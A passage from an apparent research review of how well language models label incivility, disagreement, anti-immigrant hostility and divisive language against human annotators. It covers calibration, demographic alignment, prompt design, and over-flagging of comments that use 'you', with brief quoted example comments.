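GPT-4o's column follows the human votes closely. Where two people in five called a tweet offensive, it flagged about two tweets in five. The other three models flagged contested tweets more often than people did, which fits the paper's conclusion that models tend to call doubtful tweets offensive. The strength of this tendency varies by model. GPT-4o flagged 35% of the whole collection and GPT-3.5 flagged 59%, while 34% of all human votes were "offensive".

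GPT-4o reproduced the spread only across many tweets, and was usually sure of its answer on any one tweet. To estimate confidence, Lu and colleagues asked each question at five settings of temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's output, and averaged the five labels. They took the squared difference between this average and the share of people who had voted "offensive". GPT-4o's mean squared difference was 0.05 on unanimous tweets and 0.19 on tweets that split annotators three to two. On the split tweets, a model that always answered "50%" would score 0.01. A model that was always certain, and sided with the majority as often as GPT-4o did, would score 0.24, which is much closer to GPT-4o's score.

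The method exaggerates confidence somewhat, because low temperatures favour the more likely answer. A model whose underlying probabilities matched a 60–40 split would average about 75% across the five settings. Its squared error would be only about 0.06, so most of GPT-4o's overconfidence did not come from the method.

Muscato and colleagues found that asking smaller models directly for the distribution of annotators' labels did not help. They asked four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to choose one label, list a vote for each annotator, or state a probability for each label. When asked for probabilities, the models tended to give the same few answers, such as 0.9 and 0.1, regardless of the tweet. When asked for separate votes, they often made every vote the same. The researchers got closer to the human distribution by asking for a single label and using the probabilities the model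 assigned to the possible labels.

A prompt that told the model to consider several perspectives and act as an expert also helped in some cases. On MD-Agreement, it cut the divergence for DeepSeek's 7B model from 0.28 with a plain prompt to 0.14. The model's accuracy was still only 67%, the same as it would get by calling every tweet in the test set inoffensive.

Models may also pick a side because the prompt offers no neutral option. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) studied moral dilemmas, matters of taste and other questions that divide people. GPT-4o seldom took a neutral position unless the prompt offered one. Even when it did, the five models tested took sides much more often when judging two opposing answers than when answering the question themselves. The study did not test incivility labelling, but labelling a comment is more like judging answers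 than giving one.

Extra reasoning does not reliably help models predict how annotators will differ. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 experimental set-ups in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* and found that models trained to reason towards checkable answers, as in mathematics, became worse at predicting annotator variation. Simple step-by-step prompting, however, improved predictions from models trained on human feedback. Training that rewards a single correct answer may prepare models poorly for comments that don't have one.

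Training on the votes themselves works better. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained Qwen-3 8B to give a label, an explanation and a confidence score, and rewarded scores close to the human split. On MD-Agreement, the average gap between the model's probabilities and the annotators' fell from 0.27 to 0.16, and accuracy rose from 67% to 84%. Ordinary training on majority labels had already reduced the gap to 0.20, so about two thirds of the improvement did not require the vote split. A version trained on sarcasm instead of offensive tweets improved less, with a gap of 0.23 on MD-Agreement. To reproduce the spread of opinion, a researcher therefore probably needs training comments from a similar collection, each labelled by several people.

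### Labels that no person gave

A model can also choose a label that nobody on the panel chose. Lai and colleagues call this a ghost prediction and count the share of texts on which it happens. With a yes-or-no label, this can happen only when the panel was unanimous. The figures for MD-Agreement imply ghost prediction rates of 2.5% for GPT-4o and 8.9% for GPT-3.5.

Lai and colleagues tested two small open models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and two larger ones (7 to 8 billion) on four datasets in which people had rated hate speech, unacceptability, offensiveness or violence on four- or five-point scales. The small models usually made more ghost predictions, meaning labels that no annotator had chosen, and were more confident overall. However, the larger models were more confident in their ghost predictions. Low confidence is therefore an unreliable sign of a ghost prediction.

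A ghost prediction may still match the view of people outside the panel. If one person in ten would choose a given rating, the chance that none of six annotators chooses it is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With 32 annotators, the chance is 3%. Three of the collections had fewer than six annotators per text on average, while the offensiveness collection had 32, and every model had its lowest rate of ghost predictions there. Part of that difference comes from the number of annotators, which makes the rates hard to compare between collections.

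### Whether models side with particular groups

If annotators differ partly because of who they are, a model that gives each comment a single label may consistently reflect one group's judgments. Critics fear that this group will usually be the majority, and that researchers who rely on model labels will treat the majority's idea of rudeness as everyone's.

Lai and colleagues report some evidence for this concern. They summarised the mismatch between a model's ghost predictions and the human ratings in three numbers, and did the same for the mismatch with each annotator in the offensiveness collection. They then selected the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. If demographic group made no difference, about 25% of every group would be in that quarter. With model profiles from the other three collections, it included 21–22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 28–29%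 of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

The researchers suggest that the models share gaps in their training text, because all four gave almost identical results. But the method, or how these annotators used the rating scale, could also produce figures that hardly change with the model or the collection. The pattern did not hold when the model profiles came from the offensiveness collection itself. The share of young men from sub-Saharan Africa in the most similar quarter was 13% for Llama 3.2 1B and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B.

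Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reach the opposite conclusion. They used four collections of text, two labelled for toxicity, one for offensiveness and one for politeness. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled every text using three prompts, and the researchers compared each label with each annotator's label for the same text. They then estimated how the chance of a match varied with the annotator's gender, race and education.

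The estimated probability that a model's label matched an annotator's ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across demographic groups. Which group the models matched more often also changed with the data, from White annotators on offensiveness and politeness to non-White annotators in one of the toxicity collections. The amount of variation in annotators' labels for a text predicted a match far better than any demographic trait did. The choice of model and prompt also mattered, though less consistently. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

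The strong effect of annotator variation comes partly from the measure itself, since no label can match more than three of five people when they split three to two. The finding about demographics barely changed when the researchers left annotator variation out of the calculation, so it still stands. A more serious limitation is that they compared broad groups, such as White and non-White, which can hide differences within each group.

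Equal match rates would not show that a model is neutral between two groups, either. For example, one group might flag 20 of 100 comments, a second group might flag those 20 and 20 more, and a model might flag the first 20 and 10 of the additional 20. The model would match each group on 90 comments, but it would flag 10 too many by the first group's standard and 10 too few by the second's.

Alipour and colleagues help to explain why studies disagree about which groups of annotators the models match best. They combined 219,359 annotations from five collections and compared them with labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Allowing for differences between collections, gender and ethnicity explained very little about when a model matched an annotator (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). The figure rose to 0.213 when they added the difficulty of the text, the annotator's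 sensitivity, agreement within the annotator's group and the label the annotator gave. Sensitive annotators matched the models more often. A group can therefore look favoured because its members in one collection had low thresholds for offence, or because they happened to receive clearer texts.

One gap remained, between Black and White annotators. In all five collections, the models' labels correlated more closely with the average ratings of White annotators than with those of Black annotators. After the adjustments, the odds of an exact match were about 11% lower for a Black annotator than for a White one, a difference of roughly three percentage points, since about 60% of all annotations matched. The gap is small for any single label, but it is consistently in the same direction, so collecting more labels from the same model would not remove it.

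The evidence goes against a large, general bias towards majority groups, at least for gender, race and education in English-language data, but it does not rule out smaller consistent gaps. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Alipour and colleagues tested political beliefs or attitudes to free speech, which may matter more than demographics when people judge a rude political comment.

### Estimating a group's view

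A researcher may want to know what share of a group would find a comment toxic, rather than get a single label for it. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a model's estimate of this share can sometimes be better than one based on the labels of a few group members.

The argument rests on sampling error. Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's label is either 0 or 1, and its expected squared error as an estimate of 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging the labels of k women reduces the error to 0.24 / k, which is 0.048 for five women. A model whose estimate is off by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.04, slightly lower than the expected error of the five-woman average.

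The test used 120 online comments, each labelled for toxicity by at least 50 members of the group the comment targeted. Models and a separate set of people estimated what percentage of the group would call each comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. It was more accurate than one person's estimate, because people tended to underestimate how many members of a group would call a comment toxic.

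The models' advantage applies to small human panels, because more human labels keep reducing the sampling error, while repeated answers from one model mostly repeat its bias. Changing the model was also enough to reverse the comparison with human estimators, which may explain why these results differ so much from the stock answers that Muscato and colleagues got from small models.

Models were worse at predicting the judgments of narrower and less common groups. On a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the error of GPT-OSS 120B, a large open model from OpenAI, rose as the group became more specific and was higher for Black raters than for White ones. People were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes increased the error, because the model switched from estimating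 how people would react to applying its own rules for what counts as toxic.

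## Telling disagreement from hostility

Disagreement is harder to label than rudeness because it depends on what the comment is replying to. "The buses need that street" opposes someone who wants to close Mill Street to cars but supports someone who wants to keep it open. Disagreement also needs no particular vocabulary, and it can be ironic ("Great, the buses can fly") or implied ("Have you ever tried walking there from the station?"). An annotator who cannot see the earlier comment or does not know the subject has to guess, and may take rude wording as a sign of disagreement.

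### Ways of asking about disagreement

Researchers ask about disagreement in several ways, so the same text can get different labels. Suppose one person writes "Close Mill Street to cars, it will halve the pollution", and another replies "It won't do much for pollution, but the shops would gain."

| Task | Question | Label for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reply pair | Does the reply agree with the comment it answers? | Disagree, or neutral if partial agreement counts as neutral |
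| Stance | Is the writer for or against closing the street? | For |
| Objection | Is the writer telling someone to stop speaking in a certain way? | No |

Confusing these tasks produces bad labels. *Agree to Disagree* (2017) used a dataset from a debate website in which a reply counted as disagreement if its writer had joined the opposite side of the debate. One parent joked that a slow child eats "breakslow" instead of breakfast. Another user replied that this was cute, and the reply was labeled as disagreement.

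Stance labels suit research on opinions about a topic or claim, although models tend to label texts as neutral even when they take a side (neutrality bias). Objection labels suit research on how users police one another. *SPOT* (2025), for example, contains 43,305 French Facebook comments, labelled for whether they intervene critically in discussions of links flagged as false information. Reply pairs come closest to disagreement as Rossini's coders understood it.

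### Models on reply pairs

*DEBAGREEMENT* (Pougué-Biyong, Semenova and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of this kind. In it, 529 trained annotators labelled pairs of comments and replies from five political forums on Reddit as agree, neutral, disagree or unsure. Three to five annotators saw each pair, along with the post that started the discussion. They were unanimous on only 33% of pairs. The researchers dropped 6,246 pairs because the final label was "unsure" or the annotators agreed too little, which left 42,894.

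The language models of the time, trained on the older pairs and tested on the newest, labelled 62% to 64% of the test pairs correctly. BERT, a small Google model, correctly labelled 74% of the disagreements but only 44% of the neutral replies, and it labelled 28% of the neutral replies as disagreement. Its published error rates imply that it labelled about 640 of the 1,574 test pairs as disagreement, compared with 557 in the reference labels, so a researcher using its labels would have overestimated disagreement by about 15%.

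The comments in the collection may also be easier to label than those in a real quarrel. Pougué-Biyong and colleagues noticed that long exchanges between people with opposing views often turned into insults with little substance, so they kept only first-level comments and direct replies to them. They also removed comments of fewer than ten words, which excludes replies such as "Nope" and "Source?".

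*CARE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied newer models to the same data and identified two problems. The models used the label "neutral" differently from the annotators, and models trained on the pairs relied on cues that merely tend to accompany disagreement. To address the first problem, the researchers had GPT-4o read about 50 examples and list the forms a neutral reply can take, such as giving information without taking a side, then added this list to the prompt.

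For the second problem, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on explanations of correct labels, criticisms of faulty explanations, and rewritten replies. In the rewritten replies, GPT-4o changed the position and as little else as possible, so that topic and style no longer revealed the correct label. They report better results than earlier methods both with prompting alone and after training. A version that also changed the tone, making a polite disagreement rude and a rude one polite, would test more directly whether a model confuses tone with position.

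Prompting alone can still do worse than training a small model on labelled examples. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether models could tell if each of 900 Reddit comments expressed belief in a false claim, corrected it or did neither. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached a macro F1 of 0.62 after training on a few hundred comments per topic. The best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50, though it received no labelled examples.

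### Attacking a person or a claim

Once an annotator has recognised an objection, the next difficulty is deciding whether it attacks what someone said ("that claim is dimwitted") or the speaker ("you are dimwitted"). Green, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on this distinction. They used 560 YouTube and Twitter comments from 2021 whose writers confronted other users over speech they found offensive or wrong. Crowd workers, each trained to recognise one of seven tactics, had labelled the comments in an earlier study.

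The researchers tried four prompts. Three asked the model to pick one tactic from the list, and the fourth asked for a separate yes-or-no answer, with a reason, for each tactic. The table shows GPT-4's results on four of the tactics with the yes-or-no prompt. The number of comments it flagged and its kappa with the human labels are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Tactic | Flagged by people | Flagged by GPT-4 | Alpha between people | GPT-4's F1 | GPT-4's kappa |
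|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on what was said | 87 | 372 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Attack on the person | 270 | 309 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Telling someone to stop or leave | 40 | 83 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Physical threat | 17 | 22 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Green and colleagues compare GPT-4's F1 directly with the human annotators' alpha, which makes GPT-4 look better than people at spotting personal attacks (0.74 against 0.65). But F1 doesn't correct for chance, and GPT-4 falls well short of people on kappa, which is more comparable to alpha. People easily recognised attacks on what was said, but GPT-4's labels for this tactic were almost unrelated to theirs.

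The prompt also changed the counts. When GPT-4 had to pick one tactic per comment using the definitions, it labelled only 11 comments as attacks on what was said, down from 372, and 129 as attacks on the person, down from 309. It labelled 303 comments, more than half, as "logical disqualification", a label that people had given to 146. Many of the extra ones were probably personal attacks that the model misclassified as arguments. People had given 647 labels to the 560 comments, so a model limited to one label per comment had to miss at least 87 labels.

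No combination of model and prompt exceeded an F1 of 0.41 for attacks on what was said. GPT-4o generally matched or outperformed GPT-4 with the pick-one prompts but failed with the yes-or-no prompt, where it identified no physical threats. It reached an F1 of 0.91 for such threats with one of the other prompts. Green and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have become too specialised, but the failure looks more like a problem with the question or answer format than an inability to recognise threats.

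GPT-4's explanations help locate some of its errors. It interpreted "Let's go Brandon", a coded insult to President Biden, as encouragement of someone called Brandon. It labelled "You're a Trump supporter. How much more dimwitted can you get?" as an attack on content, although the insult is aimed at the user. When another commenter complained of being called a liar and called the other user a "snowflake", GPT-4 cited the word "liar" as evidence of an attack on content.

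Green and colleagues also found GPT-4's stated reasons inconsistent. One user wrote that Thomas Jefferson had predicted a need for regular revolution and added "I'm ready." GPT-4 wrote that this implied readiness for drastic action but did not threaten a specific person or group. The researchers see a contradiction, though the two statements are compatible if a threat must have a specific target. The model generates a reason along with each label, and that reason may not describe how it arrived at the label. The researchers also lacked the comments that users were replying to, which makes some targets hard for people or models to identify.

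These models are old, but newer ones still differ in how they recognise attacks. *Analysing Personal Attacks in U.S. Presidential Debates* (2025) compared models including DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Some missed attacks that depended on context, and others labelled neutral statements as attacks.

### Criticising a policy or a group

Disagreement can also be hard to tell from hostility when a political comment criticises a policy that affects a group. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) examines hostility towards immigrants, which is closer to intolerance than to incivility, in comments on the TikTok accounts of six German parties. The annotators had to separate attacks on immigrants from disagreement with the government's immigration policy.

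In a pilot, ten crowd workers answered a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and agreed poorly (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.175). The researchers then split the question in two:

1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively?

A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. With these questions, six new workers reached an alpha of 0.49 on 200 comments that all six labelled, and 0.43 on 950 that three of them labelled. Some of the improvement may come from screening, since the researchers had excluded two candidates, one for very low agreement with the rest.

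The workers labelled 5,000 of the 25,974 comments that a Llama model had identified as about immigration. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 twice, once with a single question and once with the two questions. Qwen3.5, a large open model, answered the two questions with and without its reasoning mode. The false-alarm and miss rates below are calculated from the published shares and agreement on the 5,000 comments.

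| Annotator | Share flagged | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 23% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40% | 27% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28% | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37% | 24% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, no reasoning | 39% | 26% | 17% |

The two-question prompt reduced GPT-5.2's errors from 24% to 17% of comments. It nearly halved the false alarms, but GPT-5.2 missed many more of the comments that people considered hostile. All the false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be for the full collection, because the researchers deliberately included extra comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged with the single question.

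That sampling also affects a comparison in the paper. GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8% of the full collection with two questions, which Hakimi and colleagues note is close to the 21.7% that people flagged in the test set. But only the test set has the extra comments. Weighting it to match the full collection lowers the human figure to about 19%, so GPT-5.2 still over-flagged slightly.

### One comment, two prompts

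One comment in the data is a rhetorical question about the opening of Germany's border in 2015: "Wer war denn 2015 der Auslöser?" ("Who caused this in 2015?"). The human annotators did not consider it anti-immigrant.

The single-question prompt defined anti-immigrant comments as those expressing negative sentiment, hostility, fear or opposition towards immigrants "or immigration policies", including by subtle implication. The comment seems to criticise an immigration policy, so it fits this definition, and GPT-5.2 flagged it.

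With the two-question prompt, the answer to the first question is yes, because the comment alludes to immigration policy. The second answer should be no, because the commenter blames whoever made the decision and says nothing about immigrants. These answers give the label "not anti-immigrant", which matches the human label. A model can still answer the second question incorrectly if it interprets "this" as harm done by immigrants.

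Hakimi and colleagues argue that splitting the question helps because it stops the model from applying the hostility label just because a text uses words about immigration in a negative tone. This is plausible, but the two prompts also define hostility differently. Only the single-question prompt counts opposition to immigration policies in general as hostility, so some of the improvement may come from the better definition in the split prompt. A fair test would use the same definition in both.

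### Where the split did not help

The researchers grouped the comments into 22 topics and compared the share that people and models flagged in each. The improvement was uneven, as five of the topics show.

| Topic | Comments | People | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
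| Hostility towards individuals | 213 | 13% | 35% | 16% | 40% |
| Angela Merkel, her party and 2015 | 218 | 18% | 44% | 39% | 43% |
| Border control | 51 | 33% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| Islam | 38 | 66% | 87% | 63% | 92% |

Every model variant flagged far more border-control comments than people did. The gap ranged from 45 to 63 percentage points, and Qwen3.5 without reasoning flagged 96% of the comments. People disagreed with each other a great deal on this topic (alpha was 0.06 on the 13 comments that several of them labelled), but noisy human labels alone can't explain a gap that wide.

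The codebook may be partly responsible. It lists "calls for stricter borders" among the signs of a negative portrayal, so a model that follows it literally will label a polite policy demand as hostile. An expert who relabelled 120 comments took a narrower view, noting beside some that the comment argued for restrictions without clearly disparaging anyone. The expert and Qwen3.5 differed on 29 of the 120, and in 26 of those cases only Qwen3.5 had flagged the comment.

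Hakimi and colleagues note that border control has little effect on their overall results because it makes up only about 1% of the test set. The comments about Merkel and 2015 matter more. With two questions, GPT-5.2 flagged about 46 more of these comments than people did, compared with 25 more about border control. Both topics involve blaming politicians for immigration policy, which suggests that GPT-5.2 mistakes policy criticism for hostility more widely than the border-control figures alone indicate.

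The figures for Islam show a different problem. With two questions, GPT-5.2 flagged nearly the same share of comments as people did, but its labels matched theirs on only half of the comments. That is no better than chance, since two annotators flagging comments at random at these rates would agree on 54%.

### Human and model labels as training data

Researchers often use a large model's labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small models on either human or model labels and tested them on 85% of the 1,200 comments that several people had labelled. The table gives the macro F1, averaged over ten training runs.

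| Training labels | German BERT | ModernGBERT | GBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2, two questions | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2, two questions | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2, one question | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0.742 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5, two questions | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

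GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful for training classifiers as the same number of human labels. A set of GPT-5.2 labels six and a half times as large was better for three of the four classifiers and cost $28, compared with $316 for the human labels. However, the human training labels were of the cheapest kind, with only one worker per comment. In the main round, one worker flagged 37% of comments and three others only 16% to 17%, so the classifiers learned from several different standards.

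The paper concludes that only the two-question prompt gives model labels this advantage. Its results support that for 3,800 labels, where classifiers trained on one-question labels scored 0.703 to 0.710, below those trained on human labels. But with 24,774 labels, the one-question prompt also beat human labels for three classifiers and tied for the fourth. The choice of prompt matters more for counting hostile comments than for training a classifier with a high F1.

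Model labels also made the classifiers more confident in their mistakes. The share of errors made with over 90% confidence was 2% to 14% with human labels, 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's two-question labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. A researcher who checks only the low-confidence labels by hand would find fewer of these errors.

The study also tested active learning, in which a classifier repeatedly selects the comments whose labels should improve it most. With up to 530 labels, this was not reliably better than choosing comments at random, whether people or models supplied the labels. The Llama model had already removed irrelevant comments, which may have reduced the benefit of active learning.

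### Hostility inside an argument

The opposite error is to detect the argument but miss the hostility. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) had ten trained annotators and six open models label short excerpts from discussions. The labels recorded whether a facilitator, someone who helps a discussion go well, should encourage some behaviour, discourage some, do both or stay out. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

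Overall, the models recommended intervention much more often than people did. The researchers closely examined 36 excerpts on which no person agreed with the majority of models.

| Judgement | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 5% | 52% |
| Discourage | 30% | 23% |
| Both | 4% | 19% |
| Stay out | 61% | 6% |

Many of these excerpts had almost no content beyond greetings, thanks or a moderator managing turns ("All right. We get it"), and models treated them as contributions worth encouraging. In a study of disagreement, the same tendency could lead models to label procedural replies as agreement or disagreement, much as BERT did with neutral replies on Reddit.

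In another excerpt, from an argument about gender roles and childcare, one user aimed a crude description of pregnancy at another, who called it a poor argument. All ten people and both Llama models chose to discourage this. Three other models chose to encourage it, and the remaining one chose both. Tsirmpas and colleagues suggest that the models responded to the exchange of arguments but not to how the users delivered them. They chose the 36 excerpts for being extreme, so the excerpts show what kinds of error occur but not how often. The task also differs from labelling incivility, because an annotator may find a comment rude and still think a facilitator should leave it alone.

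### Divisive language

A comment can also make a disagreement more hostile without using a rude word. In *Detecting Divisive Language*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) define divisive language as language that attributes political or social disagreement to people's group identities. One of their examples is "No real Christian would vote for Harris." It contains no insult or swear word, but it treats a person's vote as a test of whether they are Christian. "That Judge needs to be removed from the courts" is not divisive, because it opposes one person without mentioning a group.

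Toxicity is a poor substitute for divisiveness, because a calm sentence can be divisive and a toxic insult to an individual may not be. Divisiveness overlaps with Rossini's concept of intolerance, but a comment that attributes someone's vote to their religion can be divisive without attacking the religious group or denying it rights.

He and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 10,000 YouTube comments about the 2024 American election and used 9,000 of them to train Llama 3.1 8B. On 400 comments labelled by people, Llama's accuracy was 54% before training, 77% after training on the labels alone and 83% after training on the labels with GPT-5.2's written analyses. Llama then labelled another 990,000 comments, which the researchers used to train RoBERTa. RoBERTa also reached 83%, compared with 63% when trained on only the 9,000.

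With 400 test comments, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four to five percentage points. He and colleagues do not report how many of the comments were divisive, or the false-alarm and miss rates, so readers can't tell whether the classifier flags too many comments. They also say the classifier finds polarising comments that toxicity tools miss, but they report no test of a toxicity tool on the same comments. Their examples show that polarisation and toxicity are different concepts, but not how many comments the tools would classify differently.

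## The word "you" and other wording that triggers false flags

A model can mistake a civil comment for an uncivil one because the comment contains words that often appear in insults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are uncivil, and "you" appears in 60% of the uncivil comments and 30% of the civil ones. A comment with "you" is three times as likely to be uncivil as a comment without it (18% against 6%). The word is useful evidence, but more than four in five of the comments that contain it are still civil. A model that relies on it too heavily will catch more insults but also flag many ordinary replies, because people usually address the person they disagree with.

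Yue and Vance found this pattern in the news comments described earlier. They counted "you", "your", "yourself" and similar forms in each comment, including general uses such as "you never know". They then measured how often different annotators flagged comments that the crowd's majority had not called toxic.

| Annotator | No second-person words | Four or more | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% | 1.7 |
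| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% | 3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% | 3.1 |

The human row compares one randomly chosen rater with the majority of the comment's other raters. Yue and Vance used Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, as a stand-in for Perspective. Among the harmless comments that used "you" most, Haiku wrongly flagged half and a human rater wrongly flagged a tenth. Wrong flags also rose with the use of "you" within each of five bands of comment length, which matters because long comments have more room for both "you" and insults.

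### Changing only the pronoun

Comments that address someone may differ from other comments in many ways, such as by containing more questions or objections. To isolate the effect of the word "you", Yue and Vance replaced second-person pronouns with third-person ones, so that "You're lecturing a fence post" became "They're lecturing a fence post". They also made the reverse edit in comments that contained "they" but no "you". The models labelled the original and edited versions in one shuffled batch, without seeing the comment each one answered.

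In the table, harmless comments are those that fewer than a fifth of raters called toxic. Deep replies are at least two levels below the comment that started the thread.

| Edit | Comments | Flagged by Haiku | Flagged by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" to "they" | Harmless deep replies | 28.4% → 19.5% | 33.6% → 21.9% |
| | Harmless opening comments | 22.7% → 19.9% | 21.9% → 18.1% |
| | Toxic comments | 74.0% → 65.1% | 78.8% → 70.2% |
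| "They" to "you" | Harmless deep replies | 9.8% → 14.6% | 13.8% → 20.1% |
| | Harmless opening comments | 17.0% → 22.1% | 17.6% → 23.6% |
| | Toxic comments | 63.1% → 68.6% | 70.8% → 75.1% |

Removing "you" lowered the flag rate in every group and adding it raised the rate, so the pronoun itself affects the label. The same happened with toxic comments, so a researcher who removed "you" from all comments before labelling them would also miss more real insults.

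Removing "you" had a larger effect on deep replies than on opening comments, although both averaged slightly more than two second-person words. Yue and Vance think this is because "you" deep in a thread usually means the person being answered, and the models respond to this kind of address.

The editing rule sometimes produced bad grammar, such as changing "I bet you're wrong" to "I bet them're wrong", and clumsy text might change a label by itself. Yue and Vance therefore had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person, with instructions to keep the meaning, tone and politeness. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the harmless deep replies with "you" and 18.1% in the third person, almost the same difference as with the editing rule.

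However, no human raters judged the edited comments. They might also have found some of them milder than the originals, since an insult to someone's face is arguably worse than the same remark about an absent person. Judging by the small rise in the human row of the first table, this effect would probably be modest.

The word "you" accounts for only part of the over-flagging. Haiku's flag rate was 39 percentage points higher for harmless comments with four or more second-person words than for those with no "you". Replacing these words lowered the rate by 12 points, so they accounted for about a third of the gap, and the rest presumably came from whatever else tends to accompany them. In a sample of 60,668 comments, rewriting every comment that contained "you" reduced Haiku's false-alarm rate from 18.8% to 15.8%, so most of its false alarms had other causes. The pronoun still matters for research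 on arguments because it concentrates errors in replies, enough to make toxicity appear to rise as threads get deeper.

### Other models and other forums

Haiku and Sonnet flagged too many comments in general, which could have exaggerated their sensitivity to "you". Yue and Vance therefore also compared seven models when each flagged about as many comments as humans had labeled toxic. Every model still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words several times as often as those with none. The ratio was 3.3 for Qwen and Granite, 3.6 for Gemma, 4.0 for OLMo-2, 4.3 for Sonnet, 5.0 for Llama and 5.1 for Haiku.

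Detoxify's ratio of 3.2 is almost as high as Qwen's, so the problem is not unique to language models. The number of errors also differed widely, which the ratios don't show. With the matched flag rate, Qwen flagged harmless comments containing "you" 4.0 percentage points more often than other harmless comments. When Haiku used its own judgement of what was toxic, the difference was 16.9 points. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false flags, but the remaining ones still fall disproportionately on comments that address someone.

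Yue and Vance repeated the test on four collections of comments from other forums, which people had labeled for abuse, hate speech or personal attacks. They asked the models to judge each collection for the same thing the people had. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models flagged harmless comments with "you" than harmless comments without it.

| Collection | Question | Haiku | Second model |
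|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Toxicity | 16.9 | 4.0 (Qwen) |
| Reddit threads | Abuse | 5.4 | 5.7 (Sonnet) |
| Reddit conversations found with hate keywords | Hate speech | 2.9 | 1.9 (Gemma) |
| Gab conversations found with hate keywords | Hate speech | 5.9 | 5.0 (Gemma) |
| Wikipedia talk pages | Personal attack | 7.8 | 5.2 (Qwen) |

The bias was smaller than on news comments but appeared in every forum. The models over-flagged comments that addressed someone even though the prompts for abuse and personal attacks explicitly excluded disagreement and criticism of ideas or arguments.

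Asking Haiku about toxicity instead widened the gaps on the four forums to between 11 and 28 points. Some of those extra flags may be correct, since an insult can be toxic without being hate speech. Rewriting "you" in the third person lowered Haiku's flag rate on the harmless comments by 3.7 to 8.1 points, so wording contributed to the toxicity flags too.

One exception was dialogues between people and chatbots, where Haiku flagged harmless turns with "you" no more often than those without it. At every point in these dialogues, more than half of the harmless turns address the other party, so "you" may be too common there to suggest hostility.

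### Whether the raters missed real rudeness

Some of the flags counted as false alarms look reasonable. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" and "you have absolutely no idea what you are talking about", although no rater had called either comment toxic. Yue and Vance print twelve such comments, all of which Haiku stopped flagging once "you" was removed, and describe most of them as curt or rude. Only a few, such as "I recommend you also read this awesome article", are plainly harmless. The twelve are among the shortest of 64 comments whose label changed this way, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of all the false alarms were really rude.

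Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give similar examples in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. GPT models flagged "Can you read?" and "I hope you have no children in school", both of which human annotators had labelled harmless. GPT-3.5 Turbo also flagged "Yes you are", which could be a compliment or an insult depending on the comment it replies to.

Two thirds of the news comments had exactly four raters. If a quarter of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, there is a 32% chance that none of the four does. The crowd's labels therefore cannot show that every unflagged comment is harmless.

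Yue and Vance give three reasons for thinking that missed rudeness does not explain the pattern:

- About 73% of the comments with a non-toxic majority had received no toxic vote at all and no mark for an insult, threat or similar fault. Among these, Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8.3% with no second-person words to 42.9% with four or more.
- Another research team had people relabel 9,903 of the replies with the earlier comment visible. These raters called only 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% under the original labels. Knowing whom a reply addressed did not reveal rudeness that the first raters had overlooked.
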